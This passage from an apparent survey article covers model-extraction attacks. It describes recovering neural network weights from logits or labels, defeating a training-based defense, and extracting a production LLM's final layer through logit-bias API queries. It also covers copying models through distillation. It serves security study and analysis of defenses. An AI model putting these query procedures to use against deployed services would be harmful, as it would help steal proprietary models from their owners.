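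Ito and colleagues show that, for a network with n persistent and m dead units, the copy agrees with the target on a random input with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. With 100 units in total and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the two differ on at most a fraction of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ of inputs. Comparing them on a million random inputs would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing any difference.

As with the hidden box, the network almost never uses the part that an attacker can't learn. An attacker may therefore still be able to copy the network's behavior when its parameters are hard to recover.

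A deep network can have thousands of rarely switching units, so their errors could add up. But an attacker can detect the units that switch often enough to matter. In a billion random queries, a unit with ε = 10⁻⁷ would switch about 100 times. The 20-layer networks had nearly 5,000 hidden units each, and even if every unit had ε = 10⁻⁹, the copy would be wrong on at most about five inputs in a million.

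These figures apply only to the distribution that defines ε. Ito and colleagues used Gaussian noise, and a unit that never switches when given noise might switch regularly when given photographs. An attacker who wants a copy that works on photographs should therefore send photographs as well. The rare inputs still matter to an attacker who needs a perfect copy or plans to search for unusual inputs on which the target fails.

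### Full extraction from labels

In September 2026 the same three researchers carried out the first full extraction of deep trained networks from labels alone, described in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). The team behind the 2025 attack had recently added a demonstration without internal access, but its target was an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 units. They had made its weights orthogonal and adjusted its biases so that each unit was active on about half of the inputs, which meant the network had no persistent or dead units.

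One of the main obstacles was finding out which side of each crease is active. The 2025 attack follows the boundary in both directions from a bend until a unit in a later layer switches, which tends to happen sooner on the active side. This test is often wrong, so the attacker has to repeat it for each unit, starting from 100 to 1,000 different bends. Ito and colleagues replaced it with a calculation on bends the attacker has already collected, which needs no further queries. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, using 50 bends per unit, the new method got 506 of 510 units right and the old one got 337.

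The full attack succeeded on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each had only about 14,000 parameters. The attack took about 5 billion queries for four layers and 106 billion for six, or roughly 390,000 and 7.5 million queries per parameter. The attack on logits needed far fewer queries per parameter, even for a network with eight hidden layers.

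The copies gave the same label as the targets on between 98.5% and 100% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs. Ito and colleagues did not measure agreement on images. They did not recover units that were active on at most 1% of inputs, and they found no persistent units in these networks. The lowest agreement came from a network in which they had recovered all 64 hidden units, so numerical error is a more likely cause of the disagreement than missing units.

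On a wider network, the attack has so far recovered weights only in the early layers. Chen and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 units each, also without internal access. They recovered the weights up to sign for all units in the first two layers and for 26 of the 64 in the third.

### Unknown architectures and convolutional networks

Most of these attacks start with a known architecture. Shen and colleagues' attack infers the architecture as it runs, and it found the correct one for every network they tried. Their largest target had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 55,000 parameters. Extracting it took 8 to 14 million queries and 44 minutes to two and a half hours, depending on the method. On two smaller networks, the faster method took 8% and 47% longer than an attack that was given the architecture. All these experiments used logits.

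A convolutional network has more architectural details to recover. The attacker has to find the size of the image patches that the units cover, the distance between neighboring patches, how the network handles the image's edges, and the number of filters (shared sets of weights). Many networks also use pooling, which replaces a group of neighboring outputs with their average or maximum.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the recovered weights reveal the network's architecture. If a layer applies 5 × 5 filters to an image, the weights that an attacker recovers from one unit's crease are zero outside a 5 × 5 block. The block shows the filter size, and comparing the blocks of different units shows how far apart the patches are. The attacker needs these measurements to recover the weights anyway, so finding the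 architecture requires almost no additional queries.

Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of small networks with two convolutional layers, both from logits and from labels. One was a variant of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. Using logits, they also recovered the exact architecture of a network with three convolutional layers, which they had designed to combine different filter sizes, spacings and kinds of pooling. This network classified 89.3% of MNIST test images correctly.

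Convolution also helps an attacker who sees only labels. Because many units share a filter, bends from different units provide information about the same few weights. Chen and colleagues used this sharing in the first hard-label attack on convolutional networks with max pooling. They recovered both convolutional layers of a LeNet-5 (2,550 filter weights) in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries.

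### Training a network to resist

If some trained networks happen to resist weight recovery, an owner might try to train for that resistance. Kurian and Aysu proposed a defense of this kind, TraintoDefend, at NeurIPS 2025. It adds a training penalty that pushes pairs of units toward similar weights, and it requires no extra computation when the model answers queries. They reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

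In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues reported an attack adapted to this defense (*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*). They tested it on six small protected networks trained on MNIST, with access to the raw outputs. It recovered the weights of every unit in the protected layer up to sign, with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the original attack had recovered none of the units. They also describe an earlier defense, rounding the outputs, which failed against an adapted attack.

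The 48-hour result accurately described the attacks that existed at the time, but it could not show how a new attack would perform. The evidence from persistent units has the same limitation. Ito and colleagues measured how rarely random inputs make a unit switch, and showed that known attacks fail if they miss the unit. A hardness theorem would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including ones that choose their inputs more cleverly or, as cross-layer extraction already does, work without seeing the switch.

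We can rule out exact recovery by any attack only in an extreme case, where several units in a layer are active on every possible input. No number of queries can separate the individual weights of those units. But keeping these weights secret does not prevent a perfect copy, because a copy can replace the units with linear functions and give the same output as the target on every input.

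## Low-rank structure in language models

The attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to language models, but an attacker can ignore the layers and treat the model as a huge table. Each row is a possible text so far, each column is a possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and each entry is the logit, or score, that the model gives that token. If the table is regular enough, a small part of it determines the rest. The networks in the hardness proofs have no regularity that a learner can use, so premise 2, that the deployed model is like them, depends partly on whether language models have such regularity.

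### What the last layer reveals

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the hidden width. The last layer produces the logits by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's first LLaMA models, the hidden width ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

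Take a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of 2. Suppose its last layer turns the hidden state (a, b) into the logits

(a, b, a + b, 2a − b, 3b − a).

A first prompt with hidden state (3, 1) gives the logits (3, 1, 4, 5, 0), and a second with hidden state (1, 2) gives (1, 2, 3, 0, 5). A third with hidden state (2, −1) gives (2, −1, 1, 5, −5), which is the first list minus the second. Any other prompt's hidden state is also a combination of the first two hidden states, so its logits are the same combination of the first two lists. All the logit vectors therefore lie in a two-dimensional plane within the five-dimensional space.

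An attacker who has recorded the first two lists needs only the first two logits of the third, 2 and −1, to work out the combination and calculate the other three. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) use this shortcut in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to obtain full lists of scores with far fewer queries. After some preparation, the number of queries per list depends on the hidden width rather than the vocabulary size.

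The attacker can also find the hidden width by collecting lists of logits for more and more prompts until every new list is a linear combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors keep real lists from being exact combinations, so the attacker computes the singular values of the collected data, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and counts those before a sudden drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

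The same data determine W up to a change of coordinates. In the toy example, the first two lists of logits, placed side by side, form a matrix that equals W times an unknown 2 × 2 matrix of hidden states. No query can remove this ambiguity completely, because changing the coordinates of the hidden state and adjusting W to match leaves every output the same. For the smallest LLaMA model, W has about 131 million entries, roughly 2% of the model's parameters.

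Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker can recover the logits from these two features by adding a large bias to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five with the token that was already the most likely. That token serves as the reference. If a bias of 100 puts a token's logit 90 above the reference token's, its original logit was 10 below it. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every logit relative to the reference.

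With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish those numbers. They estimated that extracting the whole last layer of one of these versions would cost about $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

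OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense Carlini and colleagues suggested was to refuse queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities. An attacker who can only set biases can still find each logit by raising a token's bias until that token becomes the model's top choice, but this makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

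Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. They did suggest a way to remove the ambiguity in W. Large models often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and perhaps only one choice of coordinates gives weights that fit this format. Finding those coordinates is NP-hard in general, but as they point out, it need not be hard in every instance. The knapsack cipher was broken because its instances were easy to solve, even though the general knapsack problem is NP-hard.

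### The logit rank of a whole model

The hidden width limits the scores for one next token, but copying a model's behavior requires knowing how it would continue a text over many tokens. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) therefore studies a larger table. Each row corresponds to a history h (the text so far), and each column corresponds to a possible continuation f paired with a token z that might come after it. The entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

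Each row of the table contains everything needed to generate text after that row's history. The model has logit rank d if no submatrix of the table has rank above d. Every row is then a linear combination of d suitable rows.

A small hidden width doesn't guarantee a low logit rank. If the hidden width is 1, the logits after any text are a fixed list multiplied by a number that depends on the text, and the last layer doesn't restrict how that number varies. With a vocabulary of five tokens, and histories and continuations of ten tokens each, the table of logits for every history and continuation could have rank 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. If real models have a much lower logit rank, the reason must be in what the rest of the network computes.

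Golowich and colleagues measured parts of this table for five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Four were transformers or close relatives from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, and the fifth was Mamba, which has a different architecture. They took up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations from sources such as Wikipedia, each at most 200 characters long. They kept only 50 tokens per continuation because the full table would have had about 10¹³ entries.

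The singular values followed a power law, with the i-th roughly proportional to 1/i^α. For most models α was slightly above ½, and for the largest, OLMo-7b, it was about 0.536. When α is above ½, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum however big the table grows, so for any given relative error, some fixed rank is enough. Below ½, the rank has to grow in proportion to the table, and the full table is exponentially large. The exponent stayed nearly the same when Golowich and colleagues cut the table to a sixteenth of its size, so they expect the law to hold for much larger tables.

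This extrapolation has little margin because α = 0.536 is only slightly above the threshold of ½. If a table of unlimited size followed the law exactly with this exponent, the relative error at rank r would shrink like 1/r^0.036, and halving it would require about 230 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as they add more histories and continuations. If it eventually fell below ½, no fixed rank would be enough.

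The comparison with an untrained model is more robust. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, well below the threshold, and its table did not appear to be close to low rank. The low-rank structure emerged early in training. Training here made the model more regular than its random starting weights, which makes Premise 2 less plausible.

Golowich and colleagues also used this regularity to generate text. They expressed the row of a target prompt as a combination of the rows of other histories. To choose each new token, they appended the text generated so far to each of those histories, queried the model on the results, and combined the logits with the same coefficients. This worked to some extent even when the other histories were scrambled tokens. For a target prompt about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, the method generated this continuation from scrambled histories: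 "The station is a 24/7 transmitter reports that broadcasts to Tulsa".

However, computing the coefficients required querying the model on the target prompt followed by thousands of test continuations. An attacker might be able to avoid these queries by computing the coefficients on a different model, because Golowich and colleagues found that the relationships between histories overlap substantially across trained models. They left testing this to future work.

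### Noisy parities and the choice of queries

A low logit rank doesn't by itself make a model easy to learn. For example, a model could write n random bits and then one final bit. With probability 90%, the final bit is 1 if the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd and 0 if it is even. With probability 10%, these values are swapped. The beginning of a text affects the rest only through whether the number of 1s at the secret positions so far is odd or even, so for histories of a given length, the table has at most two different rows and its rank is at most 2.

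Learning this model from samples of its text is the noisy parity problem. Because 10% of the bits are wrong, a learner can't find the secret positions by solving linear equations, and the errors in LWE have the same effect. Cryptographers commonly assume that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can learn every model of logit rank 2 from samples.

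An attacker who chooses the text can find the secret with n + 1 queries. After n zeros the count is even, so the model gives the final bit 0 a higher score than 1. The attacker then queries again for each position, changing only that zero to a 1. If the scores switch, that position is part of the secret.

In a logit query, the attacker sends any text and receives the scores of all possible next tokens. A conditional query instead returns a random continuation of the text, which is closer to what a chat service offers. Conditional queries are also enough to solve the noisy parity problem, because the attacker can repeat each one a few dozen times and see which final bit is more common. In general, though, they provide less information than logit queries. An attacker with logit queries can simulate a conditional query by drawing one token after another, but estimating the score of a rare token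 from samples can take an enormous number of samples.

### Low-rank distributions and hidden Markov models

An earlier theorem about conditional queries concerns a table with the same kind of rows, but the entry for history h and continuation f is the probability that f follows h. A distribution over texts has rank S if this table has rank at most S for every history length.

Hidden Markov models, which language researchers used long before neural networks, have this low-rank structure. Such a model is always in one of S hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. If a history leaves the model in state A with probability 0.7 and in state B with probability 0.3, the row for that history is 0.7 times the row for A plus 0.3 times the row for B. All rows are therefore combinations of the same S rows. Hidden Markov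 models can also encode noisy parities, so they are hard to learn from samples.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that an algorithm with conditional queries can learn every distribution of rank S. Its query count and running time are polynomial in S, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within a total variation distance of η from the target, so the probabilities they assign to any set of texts differ by at most η. The attacker can then generate any amount of text from the copy without further queries. An earlier algorithm by Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang, who introduced this use of conditional queries, needed an extra condition that some of these distributions don't meet.

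For each length of history, the algorithm stores a few basis histories whose rows can express the rows of the others. To generate text, it tracks the coefficients that express the current text in terms of the basis and updates them after each token. Small errors in these updates could grow exponentially with the length of the text. Liu and Moitra prevent this by correcting the coefficients at every step, solving an optimization problem to find the closest valid combination.

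Modern language models don't have low rank in this sense. Two different Wikipedia passages have practically no likely continuations in common, so their rows have large entries in different columns, and no row is close to a combination of the others. Logits avoid this problem because even a continuation whose probability is practically zero has logits that can follow a pattern.

### The theorem for approximate logit rank

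The paper that introduced logit rank gives an efficient algorithm for learning models whose logit rank is exactly d, provided the attacker can make logit queries. Real models are at best close to low rank, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the result to such models.

A model has ε-approximate logit rank d if tables of rank d match its logits with average error at most ε. The average is over histories and continuations drawn independently from the model's own text, except that the last token of each is uniformly random. The model may therefore depart from the low-rank pattern on unusual texts. The theorem also requires the mild condition that the low-rank tables have bounded factors.

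Let T be the length of the texts, V the size of the vocabulary and η the desired total variation distance between the copy and the target. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the algorithm's small probability of failure, the theorem guarantees a copy within η if

η ≥ (T³¹ · d^9.5 · V⁴ · ε)^(1/9).

The stated number of logit queries is about T¹³d⁴V⁴/η⁴, but the count in the proof has V instead of V⁴. The running time is polynomial in the number of queries.

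The algorithm keeps a short list of test continuations for each position in the text and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw many histories from the model and query the logits after each one, followed by each test continuation. Choose a small set of basis histories that can express nearly all the others with coefficients no larger than 2.
2. Draw new texts from the model. For each, find coefficients that express the text at every position in terms of the basis and agree with the tokens that follow.
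3. Check whether these combinations also predict the logits after continuations that aren't on the list. If one fails, add that continuation to the list and start again.

In the noisy parity model, every bit before the last is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so only a continuation that reaches the final bit can separate the two kinds of history. Step 3 finds such a continuation. In general, each failure reveals a direction that the list had missed. A table of rank d has only d independent directions, so there are at most d failures at each position, up to logarithmic factors.

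Step 2 solves a single linear program for the coefficients at all positions. Updating them one token at a time could multiply their size by the number of basis histories at every step. With 100 basis histories and 20 tokens, the coefficients could grow by a factor of 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰. The correction Liu and Moitra used is easy to compute for probabilities but not for logits.

When all the checks pass, the attacker has a working copy made of stored logits and a procedure for combining them. It contains none of the target's weights and needn't resemble a transformer. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the attack on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The rank-4,000 copy wrote about a baby bear: "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

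### The distance to a practical attack

The theorem doesn't yet apply to any real language model, because the error it permits is far too small. Golowich and colleagues measured the average error for OLMo2-1b, with histories and continuations of up to 20 tokens and ranks d up to 500, and found that it shrinks roughly like 1/d^0.1. Taken literally, this formula gives an error of about 0.5 at rank 500. For T = 20, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a copy within η = 0.1, the theorem would require an error of about 10⁻⁹⁵.

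A higher rank widens the gap between the measured error and the permitted error. Doubling d reduces the measured error by about 7% but the permitted error by a factor of about 700. The number of queries is also impractical, since the bound is about 5 × 10³⁶ with the same values and the smaller count from the proof.

As with the polynomials for random networks, these are only upper bounds. Golowich and colleagues say that the permitted error must shrink as T and V grow, but they don't know whether it must also shrink as d grows. The TinyStories experiment suggests that the method can produce readable text well outside the theorem's conditions. But that model is tiny, and nobody appears to have copied a large language model this way.

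An owner can also withhold the logits. If all centered logits lie between −λ and λ, an attacker can still estimate them from conditional queries, but the number of samples needed grows like e^(2λ). For λ = 10, this factor is about 500 million, before multiplying by the vocabulary size. Some interfaces let the user raise the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the model samples a token. A high enough temperature makes rare tokens more common, so the number of samples needed grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

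It is an open problem whether conditional queries are enough without control of the temperature. Golowich and colleagues show that an accurate enough algorithm would also settle what appears to be an open question about learning certain Boolean functions from queries. This suggests that the problem is difficult, but it doesn't prove that hiding the logits protects a model.

Partial scores can also reveal a good deal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits are enough to predict, better than chance, attributes that the query did not ask about. This reveals information about the model's internal state and does not produce a copy of the model, but it is a reason not to treat a short list of scores as harmless.

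For premise 2, the theorem implies that when a model's low-rank logit structure is exact, an attacker with logit queries can learn the model efficiently, so its typical text can't depend on a pseudorandom function. The evidence for real models is weaker. The measurements cover only short texts and models of at most 7 billion parameters. They also average over ordinary text, so they could miss a hard function that only a rare password activates. A copy that is accurate on typical text would also lack that function, but many attackers would still find the copy good enough.

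## Copying behaviour on natural inputs

Most attackers train a new model on the target's answers instead of trying to recover its weights. They succeed if the new model works well on the kind of input that customers send. This is a problem for premise 3, that a useful copy requires learning in the theorem's sense. Valiant's definition requires that a learner be able to reduce its disagreement with the target to any ε, however small, but an attacker may accept much more disagreement.

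### The retraining argument

The main argument against premise 3 starts from the fact that someone has already learned the task efficiently:

1. The owner ran a practical training procedure on examples of some task, and it produced an accurate model.
2. An attacker can collect similar inputs and have the model label them.
3. The same procedure, run on those inputs and labels, should produce a model that is about as accurate.

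The argument doesn't apply to the network that hides a pseudorandom function, because its owner set the weights from a key instead of training it. For a trained model, step 1 is true by definition.

Step 3 is plausible but not a theorem. The owner's procedure worked on the true labels, while the attacker runs it on the model's labels, which include mistakes. If the procedure can tolerate those mistakes, the attacker gets a model with task accuracy close to the target's. The copy costs at most about as much as the owner's training run, plus the cost of inputs and queries. That may still be expensive. If the training run cost $100 million, the upper limit is about $100 million plus the inputs and queries.

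A copy can be about as accurate as the target without being functionally equivalent to it or even having high fidelity. Suppose the target is right on 95% of inputs and the copy on 94%. If the copy repeats all the target's errors and adds a few, the two disagree on only 1% of inputs. If they never err on the same input, they disagree on 11%, so fidelity can be anywhere from 89% to 99%. Inferring accuracy from fidelity is safer, since a copy with 99% fidelity can be at most one percentage point less accurate than the target.

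Some agreement also follows from accuracy alone. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if nobody trained one to imitate the other.

### How copies improve with more queries

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran almost exactly the experiment that the argument describes. They used up to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images to query CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only a label. In one experiment, the target and the copy were both SimpleNets with about 5 million parameters, and both started from random weights. In another, both were ResNet-34s with about 21 million parameters, and the copy started from public weights trained on other photographs.

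| Queries | SimpleNet copy, accuracy | SimpleNet copy, fidelity | ResNet-34 copy, accuracy | ResNet-34 copy, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% | 73.0% | 88.5% | 87.2% |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 79.9% | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| 20,000 | 85.4% | 86.3% | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| 45,000 | 90.3% | 90.6% | 96.7% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy of the target | 91.8% | | 93.6% | |

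The SimpleNet copy came within 1.5 points of its target's accuracy, as expected from the retraining argument. The ResNet-34 copy, which had a head start, became more accurate than its target at 20,000 queries. Its fidelity started less than one point below its accuracy, and the gap grew to about three points. Fidelity measures agreement with the target, so a copy that was always right would reach only 93.6% fidelity, which is the target's own accuracy.

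Language models that return only text don't show such a regular pattern. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, used answers from Llama-3.3-70B to train the smaller Llama-3.1-8B with six different attacks. They varied the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 for four of the attacks, and accuracy and fidelity did not both rise steadily in any of the four. Two attacks kept their accuracy at 10,000 queries but lost much of their fidelity. One likely reason is that the smaller model was already a capable chat model, so it had less to learn from the target's answers than a classifier trained from scratch would.

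In the same experiments, copies with similar accuracy differed widely in fidelity. At 1,000 queries, two attacks produced copies that averaged about 61% accuracy on six standard tests, but the copies scored 0.34 and 0.07 on a measure of how closely their text resembled the target's. The lower-scoring attack had kept only the final answers from the target's responses, so its copy could solve the same problems without writing like the target.

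### Mistakes that are harder to learn than the task

One objection to step 3 is that the model's function may be harder to learn than the true labels. As an extreme case, suppose a model is wrong on exactly 5% of inputs, selected by a pseudorandom function. No efficient attacker can predict where the mistakes are. But an attacker who learns the task gets a copy with 95% fidelity and 100% accuracy. The copy differs from the model only where the model is wrong, so it is better for someone who wants an accurate model.

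Mistakes in the labels can also prevent a procedure from learning the rest of the function. An owner with correct labels could find a hidden parity by solving linear equations. That method fails on noisy labels, so an attacker would have to switch to well-chosen queries. Step 3 therefore doesn't hold for every task and procedure.

In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, copies often failed to reproduce the target's mistakes, but this had little effect on fidelity (the share of images on which copy and target agree) because the targets were wrong on at most about 8% of images. When target and copy had the same architecture, copies trained with 45,000 queries gave the target's answer on 95% to 98% of the images it classified correctly, but on only 21% to 51% of those it got wrong. More accurate targets were therefore easier to copy faithfully, and the most accurate one (97.1%) yielded a copy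 with 96.8% fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity, although one copy of the SimpleNet target slightly exceeded that limit (91.95% against 91.76%).

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that as a teacher model improves, a student of fixed size trained on its outputs eventually gets worse, because the teacher's predictions become harder for the student to match. This limits an attacker who wants a small copy of a large model. It matters less for the retraining argument, where the attacker can train a model as large as the owner's.

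### Inputs the attacker doesn't have

Step 2 assumes that the attacker has inputs like the owner's, which may be private. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues tested an attack without such inputs. Their target was one of the best image classifiers of the time, with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images that the attacker didn't have. The attacker instead queried it with the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a public collection, and ignored their labels.

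The best copy had the correct class among its top five guesses for 94.3% of test images, compared with 97.2% for the target. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels scored 93.7%, so querying the target closed only about a sixth of the gap, and most of the benefit of the target's billion private images did not carry over to the copy. This shows how much step 2 matters, but it doesn't refute the retraining argument, because the attacker had less than 1/700 as many images, and they came from a different source.

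Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, measured this dependence by giving attackers different shares of the target's training inputs. When the target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy, an attacker with 10% of the inputs produced a copy with 79.2% accuracy, and an attacker with half of them produced one with 92.1%. Additional queries with unrelated images improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the inputs, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half.

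Shafran and colleagues also trained copies on the target's full probabilities, on its labels alone and on the true labels. All three kinds of copy were about equally accurate, so the target was useful only for labeling inputs. Earlier studies had found that training on probabilities produces better copies than training on labels, and Shafran and colleagues also saw some benefit from probabilities when the attacker had few of the right inputs. Their main result suggests that an owner with rare data, plausibly such as medical scans, is protected by the scarcity of the inputs and not by any difficulty of learning.

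How well public data can replace private inputs varies. With 45,000 queries from a public dataset of similar pictures, Oliynyk and colleagues obtained copies with accuracies of 88% to 91%, compared with about 95% for copies trained on CIFAR-10 images. With pictures from a public image generator, accuracy fell to 74% to 79%. In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) selected 1,000 to 8,500 queries from public datasets that differed from the private training data. Their copies reached 60% to 95% of the target's accuracy.

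The objection is weakest for large general-purpose models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that owners train such models on vast and largely public data, so attackers may have equally broad data.

### What a copy costs

Attackers can often copy a model with far fewer queries than the owner had training examples, particularly if they choose the queries well. The theory of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled, describes how much this choice can reduce the number of labels needed. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) treats extraction as active learning in which the attacker may make up any input.

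Suppose a model outputs −1 for every number below a secret threshold and +1 for every number above it. A learner needs roughly 1/ε random examples to reach error ε. An attacker who chooses the inputs can use binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each query and needs about log₂(1/ε) queries. For an error of 0.001, that is about 10 queries instead of roughly 1,000 random examples.

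For linear classifiers with d features, the corresponding numbers are roughly d/ε and d·log(1/ε), ignoring smaller factors. With 100 features and the same error, choosing the examples reduces the number from about 100,000 to about 1,000. The smaller number holds only under assumptions about the input distribution, such as that it is roughly bell-shaped. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most of the linear classifiers in their experiments with 900 Amazon queries, which cost $0.09 at the listed price of $0.0001 each.

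These bounds don't extend to deep networks, for which Shafran and colleagues found that having the right inputs mattered more than how the attacker chose among them. But an attacker who has the right inputs doesn't need a label for each one. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, which also trains on guessed labels for the unlabeled images. With 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 95.8% accuracy, MixMatch produced a copy with 88.0% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 53.4% with 250 queries and 86.5% with 4,000. However, the attacker had all of the target's training images without their labels, so MixMatch reduced the number of queries but not the work of collecting inputs.

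Even so, extraction may not be the cheapest way to get a model. Shafran and colleagues estimate that people could label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that generates its own images needs no data but takes about 20 million queries, which would cost $2,000 at Amazon's price. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable images could pay up to $0.80 per query before the attack cost more than labeling the whole dataset. This comparison leaves out computing costs, which for a large language model can far exceed labeling costs.

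### Abilities from reinforcement learning and search

The retraining argument assumes that the model learned from labeled examples. But its owner may also have used a long search for good solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. An attacker who has only inputs and answers can't simply rerun these procedures.

Copying a solution can be much easier than finding it, because the copier doesn't have to repeat the search done in training. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) illustrates this with functions that depend on only k of their d input bits, which are slow to learn from random examples but quick to learn with queries. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, learning from noisy examples is conjectured to take about d^k = 10³⁰ steps. Once a network has learned the function, an algorithm can recover it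 by evaluating the network on the order of k·log d + 2^k·log(1/δ) times, or about 5,000 for δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a large one. Boix-Adserà defines it as a problem distinct from learning. A learner sees only labeled examples, but a distiller receives the source model itself, including its weights, and must convert it into a model from another class, such as decision trees. Boix-Adserà's theorem shows that if a conversion to any desired accuracy is always possible, about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) sample inputs are enough, however complex the two classes are. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 460 inputs, again ignoring constants. The theorem doesn't bound the computing time.

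An attacker with query access can choose inputs but can't see the weights, and seeing them can make the problem easier. Boix-Adserà gives an efficient algorithm that converts certain networks into small decision trees by reading the values of their hidden units. With queries alone, the general problem of finding such a tree is NP-hard. But this hardness depends on requiring the answer to be a small tree, and an attacker's copy doesn't have to be one.

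Some abilities gained by search may be hard to copy. If a model works on a problem for an hour and returns only a number, an attacker who trains on the questions and answers may not find a method for getting from one to the other. The attacker can still repeat the reinforcement learning at roughly the owner's cost if the reward comes from a check that anyone can run, such as whether a program passes its tests. But if the reward came from private human judgments, the attacker can't repeat the training, so the retraining argument doesn't bound the cost of copying.

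### Copies from a different random start

Training begins with random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this limits a copy's fidelity to its target on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. A copy trained with different random choices agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. When they fixed the starting weights and the order of examples, leaving only small variations in how the hardware calculates, agreement rose only to 93.7%. On uniformly random inputs, which don't resemble clothing, agreement was 60% with different random choices and 66% with the same ones.

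They took about 93.4% agreement as the ceiling for such an attacker, even one who has the target's exact training data. The figure applies only to this task and training method, since Oliynyk and colleagues later reached 96.8% on another dataset. But extra queries don't always remove the disagreement. Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 to imitate another ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The teacher's accuracy was 70.5%, and the student agreed with the teacher on about 77% of test images. Giving the student the teacher's starting weights made no difference.

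The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible, but training did not find it. Even on the images used for training, agreement was only 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still got stuck when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. An attacker who sees only outputs has no such starting point, unless a closely related model is public.

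On an easier task, a student can copy its teacher closely without that help. Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on 200 images, so its accuracy was only about 85%. A student trained on several hundred thousand images labeled by this teacher agreed with it on more than 99% of test images, and so copied nearly all its mistakes. Recovering the weights of a small network can produce an even closer copy. Jagielski and colleagues extracted digit classifiers with one hidden layer and 100,000 parameters, and the copies disagreed with their targets on only about 2 of 10,000 test images.

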